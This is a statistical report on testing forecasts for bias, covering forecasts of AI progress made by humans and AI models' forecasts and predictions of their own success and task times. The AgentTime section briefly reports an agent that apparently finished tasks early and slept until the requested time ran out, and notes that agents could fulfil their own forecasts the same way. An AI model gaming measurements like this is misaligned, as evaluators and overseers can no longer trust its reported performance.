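The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics) both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Superforecasters on the forecasting platform Hypermind were furthest off, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved but superforecasters' were still too low, so only one group showed the learning Prieto expected.

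In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI and many other risks, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published its analysis that September. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the four main AI outcomes, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

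| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances of progress at least that fast, subtracting each from 1 gives a PIT value. With four questions the mean test's normal approximation is rough, but there is a simple exact formula. The sum of n independent uniform numbers is at most s with probability

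sⁿ/n!, for any s up to 1.

The superforecasters' four probabilities add up to 0.389, and 0.389⁴/24 is about 0.001, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.002. The experts' probabilities add up to 0.985, which gives a p-value of 0.08 by the same calculation.

These figures treat the four questions as independent, but the four surprises may have had a single cause. Three of the questions concern tests of language models, two concern mathematics, and a general acceleration in language models would have affected all four. If the PIT values have a correlation of 0.5, the four questions are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and the normal approximation gives p-values of 0.08 for superforecasters and 0.27 for experts.

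The Olympiad question is also a problem because it asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it resolved by mid-2025 only because AI won early. Another date question from the same tournament, on the first advanced AI, is still open and so is not in the record. Without the Olympiad question, the exact p-values, again assuming independence, are 0.016 and 0.24.

Forecasters in the same tournament also made large errors in the other direction, expecting too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on all of these questions,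 so they were closer to the truth on AI and further from it on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own fields. Over the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Forecasts from 2025

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 question cannot resolve below 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

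A reader's comment under that post makes the miss look smaller. The score came from a set of 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 14% is about two. When the panel was forecasting, the top four models had solved one problem each and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those that models could already solve. With so few problems, one lucky solution raises a score by almost seven percentage points. The question asks for the best score of any model, and the best of many noisy scores is usually helped by luck, so forecasters should allow for that.

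The same survey also asked about hiring at technology companies, company valuations and data centre capacity. Those questions could not resolve early just because a model did well, whereas the coding question was in effect decided within weeks. An auditor checking the survey in early 2026 would have found one clear result, which showed faster progress than forecast.

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a member of LEAP, with what happened. The third row of the table refers to the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time.

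| Quantity | His forecast | Other forecasts | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | Mostly lower | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | Lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 hours | Reached 3 hours in April |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Interval included the result | 4% | 5.7% |
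| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | – | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July |
| Annualised revenue of frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | $225bn | – | Undecided, possibly too high |

The size of the FrontierMath miss is hard to attribute to noise. Todd had expected a score of 97% in 2030, and models came within three points of that more than three years early. Of his five formal forecasts, three were inside his stated intervals or on course to be, and the other two predicted far slower progress than occurred. If the intervals were meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time. The evidence of bias therefore comes from the size and shared direction of the misses, not their number.

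Todd graded these forecasts in October, but most were due at the end of December. Because the scores being forecast can only rise, he could already identify forecasts that were too low but not ones that were too high. He also chose which forecasts to discuss after seeing how things had gone. His most dramatic example is a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He himself had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. If the solution holds, the survey's median was much too late, but choosing a milestone because it was reached would make any group of forecasters look too slow.

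His explanation also suggests that several of the misses had the same cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. If that is the main reason for the misses on mathematics, coding and revenue, they count as one surprise. He says his forecasts improved after he adjusted, towards the end of 2025.

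### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario of AI development up to the end of 2027 that includes many specific numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numbers for 2025. Both helped write the scenario, so the same people chose the predictions, decided how to measure them and graded them. For each quantity they estimated a pace, where 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

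The overall pace depends on how they average. Averaging within each category first, and then across categories, gives 58% to 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. As an invented example, suppose eight predictions about computing power all have a pace of 1, and the only prediction about valuations has a pace of 0.2. The average by prediction is 0.91 and the average by category is 0.6.

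Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the average by category. It suits categories whose predictions nearly repeat one another, for the same reason that averaging within a series suited the tournament. But it also gives a category with one odd result as much weight as a category with many results. In February 2026 they put the pace at roughly 65%. In July they reported that a preliminary analysis with more data put it nearer 75%, and Todd's figure in October is between 70% and 90%. The ten-point revision in five months suggests that any single figure is quite uncertain.

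Some of the results depend on what the forecast was in the first place. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's own model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published, which contained an error. The scenario's figures for how much AI speeds up AI research came out behind schedule mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of the starting point. Other results are clearer:

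- The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025. The scenario had 85%, so progress covered about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario had the leading company reach in June.

By September 2026 the revenue gap had widened. According to Todd, the scenario projected that the largest AI company would be making $38 billion a year by then, while Anthropic's actual revenue was around $65 billion a year.

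A pace below 1 does not establish that the scenario's authors expected too much. The scenario follows the course they thought most likely, which is a mode, and Todd notes that their modal dates are earlier than their medians. The difference can be large. Suppose the time needed to reach a milestone has a lognormal distribution, with an 80% chance of falling between half the median and twice the median. The standard deviation of its logarithm is then

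σ = ln 2 / 1.28 = 0.54,

and the mode is e^(−σ²), or about 75%, of the median. A typical milestone would arrive at 75% of the scenario's pace, and about 71% of milestones would arrive late, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. That happens to match the July figure. If the authors were surer of their dates than this, the gap between mode and median would be smaller and would explain less of the delay. Without their medians for each quantity, nobody can calculate PIT values for the scenario or include it in a test of bias.

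### One bias or several

One argument that forecasters have underestimated AI progress is that several different groups made the same mistake. Metaculus users in early 2021, Steinhardt's contestants, the superforecasters and experts of 2022 and the LEAP panel of 2025 all predicted scores on AI tests that were too low. Different organisations wrote the questions, so one badly chosen set is unlikely to be responsible. The recent misses are also the largest.

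These misses also have a plausible cause, which is a habit of extending scores in a straight line. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a model starts with a score of 2% and its odds of solving a problem double every six months, its scores will be roughly 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25% and 40%. A forecaster who sees the first two and adds two points each time will predict 12% for the last one. This error would recur on every new and difficult test, and question writers like such tests. A habit like this would make the misses a bias rather than the result of an unlucky year, because it gives a reason to expect the next miss in the same direction.

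The evidence for a consistent direction is weaker than the number of questions suggests, because people made the forecasts in about three periods, in 2021, 2022 and 2025. If the direction in each period were a coin toss, all three would agree one time in four. That calculation ignores the size of the misses, which strengthens the evidence, and it ignores that people are more likely to publish an audit after a surprise, which weakens it. There are also exceptions. On the tournament's questions due in February 2023, the benchmark results had an average PIT value of 0.47. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents to the AI Digest survey, who forecast in the winter of 2024–25, were about right on benchmarks.

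The rival view is that the direction of the error depends on what is being forecast. Its best evidence comes from forecasters who overestimated some quantities and underestimated others, which a general tendency to expect too little progress can't explain.

| Record | What forecasters gave | Who chose the questions | Forecasts too low | Forecasts too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament | Full distributions | Metaculus | Benchmarks | Papers, hardware, share prices |
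| Persuasion Tournament | Probabilities and medians | Forecasting organisation | AI tests | Progress in climate technology |
| AI Digest survey | Medians | Survey's organisers | Revenue | Public concern about technology |
| *AI 2027* | A most likely course | Scenario's authors | Revenue | Software test, valuation |

The forecasts in the low column were about AI test scores and AI companies' revenue. Those in the high column were more varied, covering physical technology, scientific output, share prices and public attention. Todd's article fits this division for the economy as a whole, because he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

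Revenue doesn't fit Prieto's picture of practical effects lagging behind test scores, since forecasters underestimated it badly. Neither does SWE-bench Verified, where scores fell short of both the scenario and the AI Digest median. A partial explanation is that when the odds of success grow at a steady rate, scores gain fewer percentage points near the top of the scale, so a forecaster who extends the recent rise in a straight line will overshoot there. One test is weak evidence for this, but the auditor could easily check it on new questions by sorting them in advance by the score at the time of the forecast and seeing whether low starting scores go with high PIT values.

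Much of the apparent link between the quantity being forecast and the direction of the miss could also be luck. The tournament's share price forecasts turned out too high because of one fall in the market, and its hardware misses were largely due to one price spike. The climate result rests on two quantities that both depend on the cost of building large industrial plants. The records best support the narrow conclusion that forecasters have usually predicted scores that were too low on AI tests that were still hard for models at the time. They give little reason to shift forecasts about hardware, papers or the wider economy in either direction.

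### Errors made on purpose

All of this assumes that forecasters were trying to give the middle of their expectations, but some have reason not to. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) examines what an auditor can conclude when errors in one direction are worse for the forecaster than errors in the other.

Suppose a forecast that is too low costs a for each unit of error, and one that is too high costs b. Raising the forecast slightly saves a whenever the result would have been higher, which has probability 1 − F(f) at a forecast of f, and costs b the rest of the time. The forecaster should stop raising it when the two balance:

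a × (1 − F(f)) = b × F(f), so F(f) = a/(a + b).

If forecasting too high and too low by the same amount are equally bad, the best forecast is the median. If forecasting too high is three times as bad, the best forecast is the 25th percentile, and results will exceed it 75% of the time. An auditor who mistook these deliberately low forecasts for medians would need about 30 independent questions to have an 80% chance of finding the "bias" with a sign test.

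Forecast errors can also be used to infer how a forecaster weighs being too high against being too low. If 75% of results exceed the forecasts, the forecaster behaves like someone who considers being too high three times as bad as being too low. Elliott and his co-authors estimate this ratio from the record, then test whether the forecaster's information could have predicted the errors that remain. The second step is needed because some ratio will fit any lopsided count. They applied the method to budget deficit forecasts for the G7 countries by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They found that allowing for unequal weights can change whether the forecasts pass a test of rationality.

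Forecasters who predict fast AI progress get criticized for it. Many readers accused Todd of believing AI companies' hype when he argued in early 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, the critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". A researcher who wants to seem cautious might publish a number below the median. The leaders of AI companies have to impress investors, so they probably have the opposite incentive, and Todd found their forecasts slightly too optimistic.

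Fear of sounding too excited about AI explains published opinions better than it explains tournament forecasts. Metaculus scores whole distributions with a rule that gives honest probabilities the best expected score, and its tournament offered prizes for accuracy. The same crowd also forecast too many papers and too much computing power in the same months, though this fear would have lowered those forecasts as well.

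## How should AI models' forecasts and self-predictions be tested for bias?

AI models can answer thousands of forecasting questions in a day, so an auditor rarely has too few answers to test. But the answers are often less independent than they look because they come from a handful of models, prompts or tasks. Models can also forecast their own work, such as whether they will finish a task and how long it will take, which raises problems that forecasts of elections or share prices don't.

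### Accuracy against skilled humans

The best AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, but *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) likens such contests to exhibitions.

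"Indistinguishable" here means that a test failed to reject equal accuracy, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.41. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects to comparing systems that keep improving with this fixed baseline.

An accurate forecaster can still have a directional bias. If a model adds b to every calibrated probability, its Brier score rises by only b², so a bias of ten percentage points raises it by 0.01. On the 1,499 questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149. That gap of 0.015 is larger than the effect of the bias, so a leaderboard could rank a biased model first.

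### A lean toward Yes

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with background text but no results. A model's lean is the average of its forecasts minus the outcomes (0 or 1). GPT-4o's forecasts were too high by 11.8 percentage points on average, Claude Sonnet's by 7.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 14.0. The Brier scores imply that single errors have a standard deviation of about 40 points, so each lean has a standard error of about 1.7 points if the questions are independent, and all three are more than four standard errors above zero. These models are now old, but the newer ones that forecast the 1,499 automated questions also leaned high, by 8 to 13 points.

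Agreement among the three models is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters. The models' errors on the same question had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula for effective sample size they count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. If unusually few of the events happened, all three models' forecasts would look too high.

Some questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen the answers. Spiro flagged 27% of questions as likely leaks because all three models were nearly certain and right, and repeated the analysis without them. That filter depends on the outcome and also removes questions that were simply easy, which makes the models look worse on the rest.

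Not every study finds a lean toward Yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models lean strongly toward Yes and others strongly toward No. It also describes a 2025 study in which Braun gave language models 37,975 variations of survey-style questions about legal texts and found a lean toward No in English. Those tasks involved classifying text or drawing logical conclusions, so they may be a poor guide to how the same models would forecast events.

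### Why the lean depends on the questions

A model can appear to favour Yes only because most questions resolve No. Suppose it makes calibrated forecasts on 60% of the questions and gives 50% on the others, where it has nothing to go on. If 29% of each group resolve Yes, as in the automated set, its average forecast is

0.6 × 0.29 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.374.

Suppose a model's forecasts on a set of yes-or-no questions average 0.374, and 29% of the questions resolve Yes. The forecasts are about 8 points too high on average. If an editor reverses every question, so that "Will the council approve the budget by June?" becomes "Will the council fail to approve the budget by June?", and the forecasts are reversed to match, then 71% resolve Yes and the average forecast is 0.626, about 8 points too low. An auditor would find that the same model leans toward Yes on the original questions and toward No on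 the reversed ones.

This model errs by ignoring how rarely such events happen. Spiro found some sign of this, since events that the models gave about a 50% chance usually happened less than half the time. A bias toward answering Yes would produce the same pattern, so outcomes for questions worded only one way can't distinguish the two explanations.

The share of questions that resolve Yes also depends on how question writers divide a topic. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) describes economic questions split into bands, such as whether inflation will be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. If the bands cover every possibility, exactly one resolves Yes, so the share is a third with three bands and a tenth with ten, whatever the inflation rate. If a model gives each of three bands a 40% probability, the total is 120%, and an auditor can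 see the error before the inflation figure is published.

### Asking a question and its negation

The same idea works for any yes-or-no question. The auditor asks for the probability that an event will happen and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that it won't. The two should add up to 1. If the model adds c to the probability of whatever event the question names, then

P(event) + P(no event) − 1 = (p + c) + (1 − p + c) − 1 = 2c.

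If a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to more than 1, half of the excess is its lean toward the named event. The check doesn't require outcomes, so an auditor can run it today on questions about 2040. The model that gives 50% when it has no information passes, because its two figures, 0.374 and 0.626, add up to 1.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures the inconsistency as the profit a trader could make, whatever happened, by betting against the two forecasts. With a for the event and b for its negation, the profit is

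V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

V is 0 when a and b add up to 1, and positive otherwise. It is 0.033 both for 70% and 15%, which add up to 85%, and for 85% and 30%, which add up to 115%. V is useful for finding incoherent forecasts, but a test for directional bias has to record whether the sum is above or below 1.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a person taking an exam, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. Their "skew" is the sum of the two answers minus 100. It was positive for 14 models, from +4.2 to +16.6 points, and negative for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). When a scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and the skew was zero.

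The paper calls a positive skew optimism, but its formula treats success and failure the same way. GPT-5.4-mini gave success about 57% on average and failure about 56%, so it leaned toward whichever outcome the question named. The paper acknowledges this joint inflation. It also concludes that Sonnet underestimates good outcomes, because Sonnet gave them an average of about 43%. That conclusion assumes the right average is near 50%, but nobody knows the true chances in invented scenarios.

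The lean differed much more between models than between languages. It also changed during post-training, when developers shape how a model responds after it has learned from text. Cho and Koshiyama compared versions from before and after this stage and found that it lowered the skew in all five pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Meta's Llama models, by 15 to 41. An auditor therefore can't assume that a lean in one version will carry over to the next.

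Even for a single model, the direction of the measured bias can depend on how the auditor obtains the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of statements and their negations. Each pair's probabilities summed to an average of 26 points below 100% when the test used the probabilities the model assigned to the first word of its answer, and 5 points above when it asked the model to write down a probability. About 70% of the written answers were either 5% or 95%, so they could show only coarse differences.

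A model can pass the check without being calibrated. If it gives 90% to an event and 10% to its negation, it is consistent, even if such events happen half the time. The check also can't show whether a model underestimates the pace of AI progress, because that requires comparing its forecasts with outcomes. There is some evidence of this error. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem within the year. AI went on to solve one, but a single event is weak evidence of a general bias.

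### Predicting their own success

In 2022, Kadavath and others asked whether language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Recent studies apply the idea to agents, models that use tools to work through long tasks.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software changes. Separate agents built on the same models estimated the probability of success, partway through the work or after seeing the finished code.

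| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate a quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

With 100 tasks, a success rate has a standard error of less than 5 points, so chance can't explain gaps of 34 to 55 points in estimates made after the work. The bias also depends on when the estimate is made. Claude's estimates were 31 points too high a quarter of the way through and 10 points too low at three quarters. They fell by about the same amount on tasks the agents went on to solve as on tasks they failed.

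Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated. They also asked models working on 499 longer software tasks for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, the opposite of the decline in the table. The two studies used different models and tasks, and an agent may judge its own unfinished work differently from someone else's.

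In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine tasks in a row, and each model earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after the model had seen its failures. Some of the Claude models declined more offers as they went along and made more money, mainly because they became more cautious and only slightly because they got better at telling which tasks they could do.

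### Hard tasks and easy tasks

A model can be overconfident on hard tasks even when it has no overall bias. Suppose its true success rate is 20% on half of the tasks and 80% on the other half. If it can tell the two halves apart but its forecasts for them are too close together, it will overestimate its success on the hard half and underestimate it on the easy half.

| Tasks | True success rate | Forecast | Forecast minus truth |
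|---|---|---|---|
| Hard half | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Easy half | 80% | 65% | −15 points |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model is unbiased over all the tasks, but 15 points overconfident on the hard ones and 15 points underconfident on the easy ones. Benchmark builders often discard tasks that current models can already solve, which leaves mostly hard ones. An auditor who tests only the remaining tasks will report overconfidence, and would do the same for any model whose predictions are imperfect.

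The model need not be miscalibrated at all. Suppose it judges the difficulty of a task correctly three times out of four. Of the tasks it judges to be hard, 75% really are, so it succeeds on

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%

of them. A forecast of 35% is then exactly right, and so is 65% for the tasks it judges to be easy. But on the tasks that really are hard, its average forecast is 0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 65% = 42.5%, which is 22.5 points above the success rate. On the easy ones it is 22.5 points below.

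Psychologists argued for decades about this pattern in people, which they called the hard-easy effect because people seemed overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In 1994, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error in judgements can make the same people look overconfident when researchers group answers by stated confidence and underconfident when they group them by the true rate. In 2000, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson argued that much of the effect came from the way researchers chose and analysed questions. One fault was that researchers used the success rate to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, which is the average forecast minus the success rate. Bad luck that lowered the success rate therefore made the questions look harder and the person look more overconfident.

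An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing tasks from the whole range the model will be given and grouping them by something settled in advance, such as the forecast itself or the time a skilled person would need for the task. In the calibrated example, grouping by forecast shows no error.

The tasks in SWE-bench Pro were a random sample, but the benchmark is hard by design. If GPT-5.2-Codex solves about 70% of the programming tasks it is usually given and can't detect that these are harder, an estimate near 70% would be reasonable. That could account for much of its 38-point gap. This explanation is less convincing for Gemini 3 Pro, whose estimates before the work began averaged 99%.

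Even a calibrated forecaster can look overconfident on failed tasks, but this effect is too small to explain the same study's results. On failed tasks, 62% of all the estimates were 70% or higher. The three models solved 28% of the tasks on average. If forecasts of 70% or more were calibrated, at least 70% of those tasks would succeed, so such forecasts could cover at most 40% of all tasks (0.28/0.7). At most 12% of all tasks would then be failures with a high forecast, which is 17% of the failures. The models were therefore miscalibrated on these tasks, but this doesn't show whether they would also overestimate themselves on an ordinary mix. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated themselves on the shorter programming tasks, but those were different models, and a single benchmark is not an ordinary mix either.

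Juslin and his colleagues' criticism may also apply less to AI. Barkan and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Xu and others, in which difficulty affected language models' calibration less than people's.

### Repeated runs

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another, so researchers often run each task several times. The auditor learns a lot about a task from ten runs of it, but little about the other tasks.

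Suppose a model gives 50% to each of 20 tasks, and the auditor runs each one ten times. The tasks come at random from the mixture above, where half have a true success rate of 20% and half 80%, so the forecasts are calibrated on average. If all 200 results were independent, the overall success rate would have a standard error of 3.5 points. But the true rates of the tasks have a variance of 0.09 and the results of single runs vary around them with a variance of 0.16, so the real standard error is

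√((0.09 + 0.16/10) / 20) = 0.073,

or 7.3 points. The 200 runs carry as much information as 47 independent results, and a 5% test that ignores the grouping finds a false bias about 34% of the time. Unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would never be worth more than 56.

As with questions in a series, the auditor should first average the runs of each task. Repeated runs still help measure how reliable the agent is on a given task. Tasks from one benchmark can also share a source of error, for instance if the model misjudges how strict its grader is, so the auditor should group by benchmark as well, using the methods for clustered questions. Questions about world events should be grouped too. Of the 1,499 automated questions, 121 concerned diplomacy over the Gaza war and 84 concerned hurricanes and extreme weather, and a single agreement or a quiet storm season could decide many of them.

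### Prompts and many models

Rewording the request can change both the size and the direction of the error. Lu asked 12 models 464 Metaculus questions, once directly and once by requesting a film script in which two famous forecasters discuss the result. On the main set of 334 questions, the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 with the direct request to 0.199 with the script. Most models gave likely events probabilities that were too high when asked directly. With the script, events that two Claude models rated about 50% likely happened about 80% of the time.

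Kaddour and colleagues found that asking agents to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, lowered overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the request lowered estimates by nearly the same amount on solved tasks (11 points) and failed ones (12 points). Any prompt that lowers all the estimates improves calibration on a hard benchmark, but the same prompt could create underconfidence on an easy one. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on the failed tasks, which would be a real gain in judgement, but with 100 tasks neither difference was significant.

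Trying many prompts and reporting the one with the least measured bias usually understates that prompt's bias, because its low score is partly luck. To avoid this, researchers can choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure its bias on another.

Testing many models also produces false positives. Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench's records for 527 forecasters, which receive the current market price on some questions. If they were all as accurate as the market, a one-sided 5% test would still make about 26 seem better by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the 527 was significantly more accurate than the market price.

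### Forecasts of how long a task will take

Task lengths range from seconds to days, so auditors should compare forecasts and results as ratios. Suppose a model forecasts 20 minutes for a task that takes 10 minutes, and 5 hours for a task that takes 10 hours. The errors average −145 minutes because the long task outweighs the short one. The ratios of forecast to actual time, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25, so the forecasts look too high. The inverse ratios also average 1.25, which makes the same forecasts look too low. The logarithms of the ratios, +0.69 and −0.69, average 0, which converts back to a geometric mean of exactly 1.

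*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, then timed the agents in separate runs.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Geometric mean of forecast ÷ actual time | Typical miss in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
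| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

These agents err in the opposite direction from people, who usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) had found a larger error, with estimates four to seven times the real duration, often because models gave minutes for tasks that took seconds. One possible reason is that models learn durations from descriptions of human work. In a preliminary test, however, estimates differed depending on whose time the question asked about. Fable 5, an earlier model, gave estimates about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. An auditor who doesn't specify whose time the question means could mistake an estimate of human time for an estimate of the model's own time, or the reverse.

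The forecast and the task need separate runs because an agent can control how long it works. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents how long to spend on a task, Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. In 14 of the 158 runs whose records they could classify, it had apparently finished early and then slept until time was up. An agent that could still see its own forecast could make it come true in the same way.

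How many tasks an audit needs depends on the spread of the log ratios. If they are roughly normal, the figures in the table imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 for both Sol and Fable. The number of independent tasks for 80% power is

n = 7.85 × 1.2² / (average log ratio)².

Sol's average is ln 3, or 1.1, and about ten tasks are enough. Fable's is ln 1.3, or 0.26, and would take about 160. The 222 tasks are also not independent. If forecasts within a benchmark had a correlation of 0.3, the tasks would carry as much information as about 40 independent ones. Sol's lean would still be clear, but Fable's could easily be due to chance.

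The small overestimates by Fable and Astra may not be bias. The question didn't specify whether the estimate in minutes should be a median or a mean. Task times have a long upper tail, and for a lognormal distribution with a log-scale standard deviation of 1.2, the mean is about twice the median (e^(1.2²/2) = 2.05). A calibrated agent that reported means would have a geometric mean ratio of about 2, higher than Fable's 1.3 or Astra's 1.4. Sol's ratio of 3 is too large for this explanation alone.

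The same study has an example of how choosing tasks by their results can distort a comparison. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in a different program on 18 questions to see whether the software around a model affects its timekeeping. They had picked six of the questions because Fable had missed a requested time on them in its usual program. Some of those misses were bad luck that fresh runs would be unlikely to repeat, so the comparison favored the new program. They concluded that their estimate of the program's effect was, if anything, too large.

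## What steps keep a small audit from reporting a bias that is not there?

Most of the false findings described so far occurred because the auditor either made a decision after seeing the results or counted related questions as separate evidence. A careful auditor makes these decisions before seeing the results and uses a test that accounts for how the questions are related.

### The steps in order

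The first five steps come before anyone looks at the outcomes. If the outcomes are in the same spreadsheet as the forecasts, a colleague can hide the outcome column.

1. List every question the forecaster answered, including the unresolved ones, and fix the date of the audit. A list that starts from known results will favour events that happened early or made the news.
2. Decide which outcome of each question counts as "faster". Once the results are in, it is easy to find a reason for flipping or dropping an awkward question.
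3. Choose the moment from which to take each forecast, such as a quarter of the way through the question's planned duration. A closing date can depend on the outcome.
4. Choose one main test, and write down how it will treat ties, annulled questions and results at the end of a scale. For directional bias, the combined mean test for numeric and yes-or-no questions is a good default.
5. Assign each question to a series and a category, because questions in one series often miss together.
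6. Run the main test on the whole set. This gives luck only one chance to produce a finding.
7. Test whether the categories differ from each other, even if the whole set shows nothing, because opposite biases can cancel out.
8. Test the single categories, with a correction for how many there are.
9. Check anything that survives on new questions.

The correction in step 8 is needed even when step 7 has already found a difference. Fisher's least significant difference, a method that skips this correction, protects against false findings only when there are no real differences (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). Suppose only one of four categories is biased, so the test in step 7 nearly always finds a difference. If the auditor then tests each of the other three at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14%.

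### Simulating a calibrated forecaster

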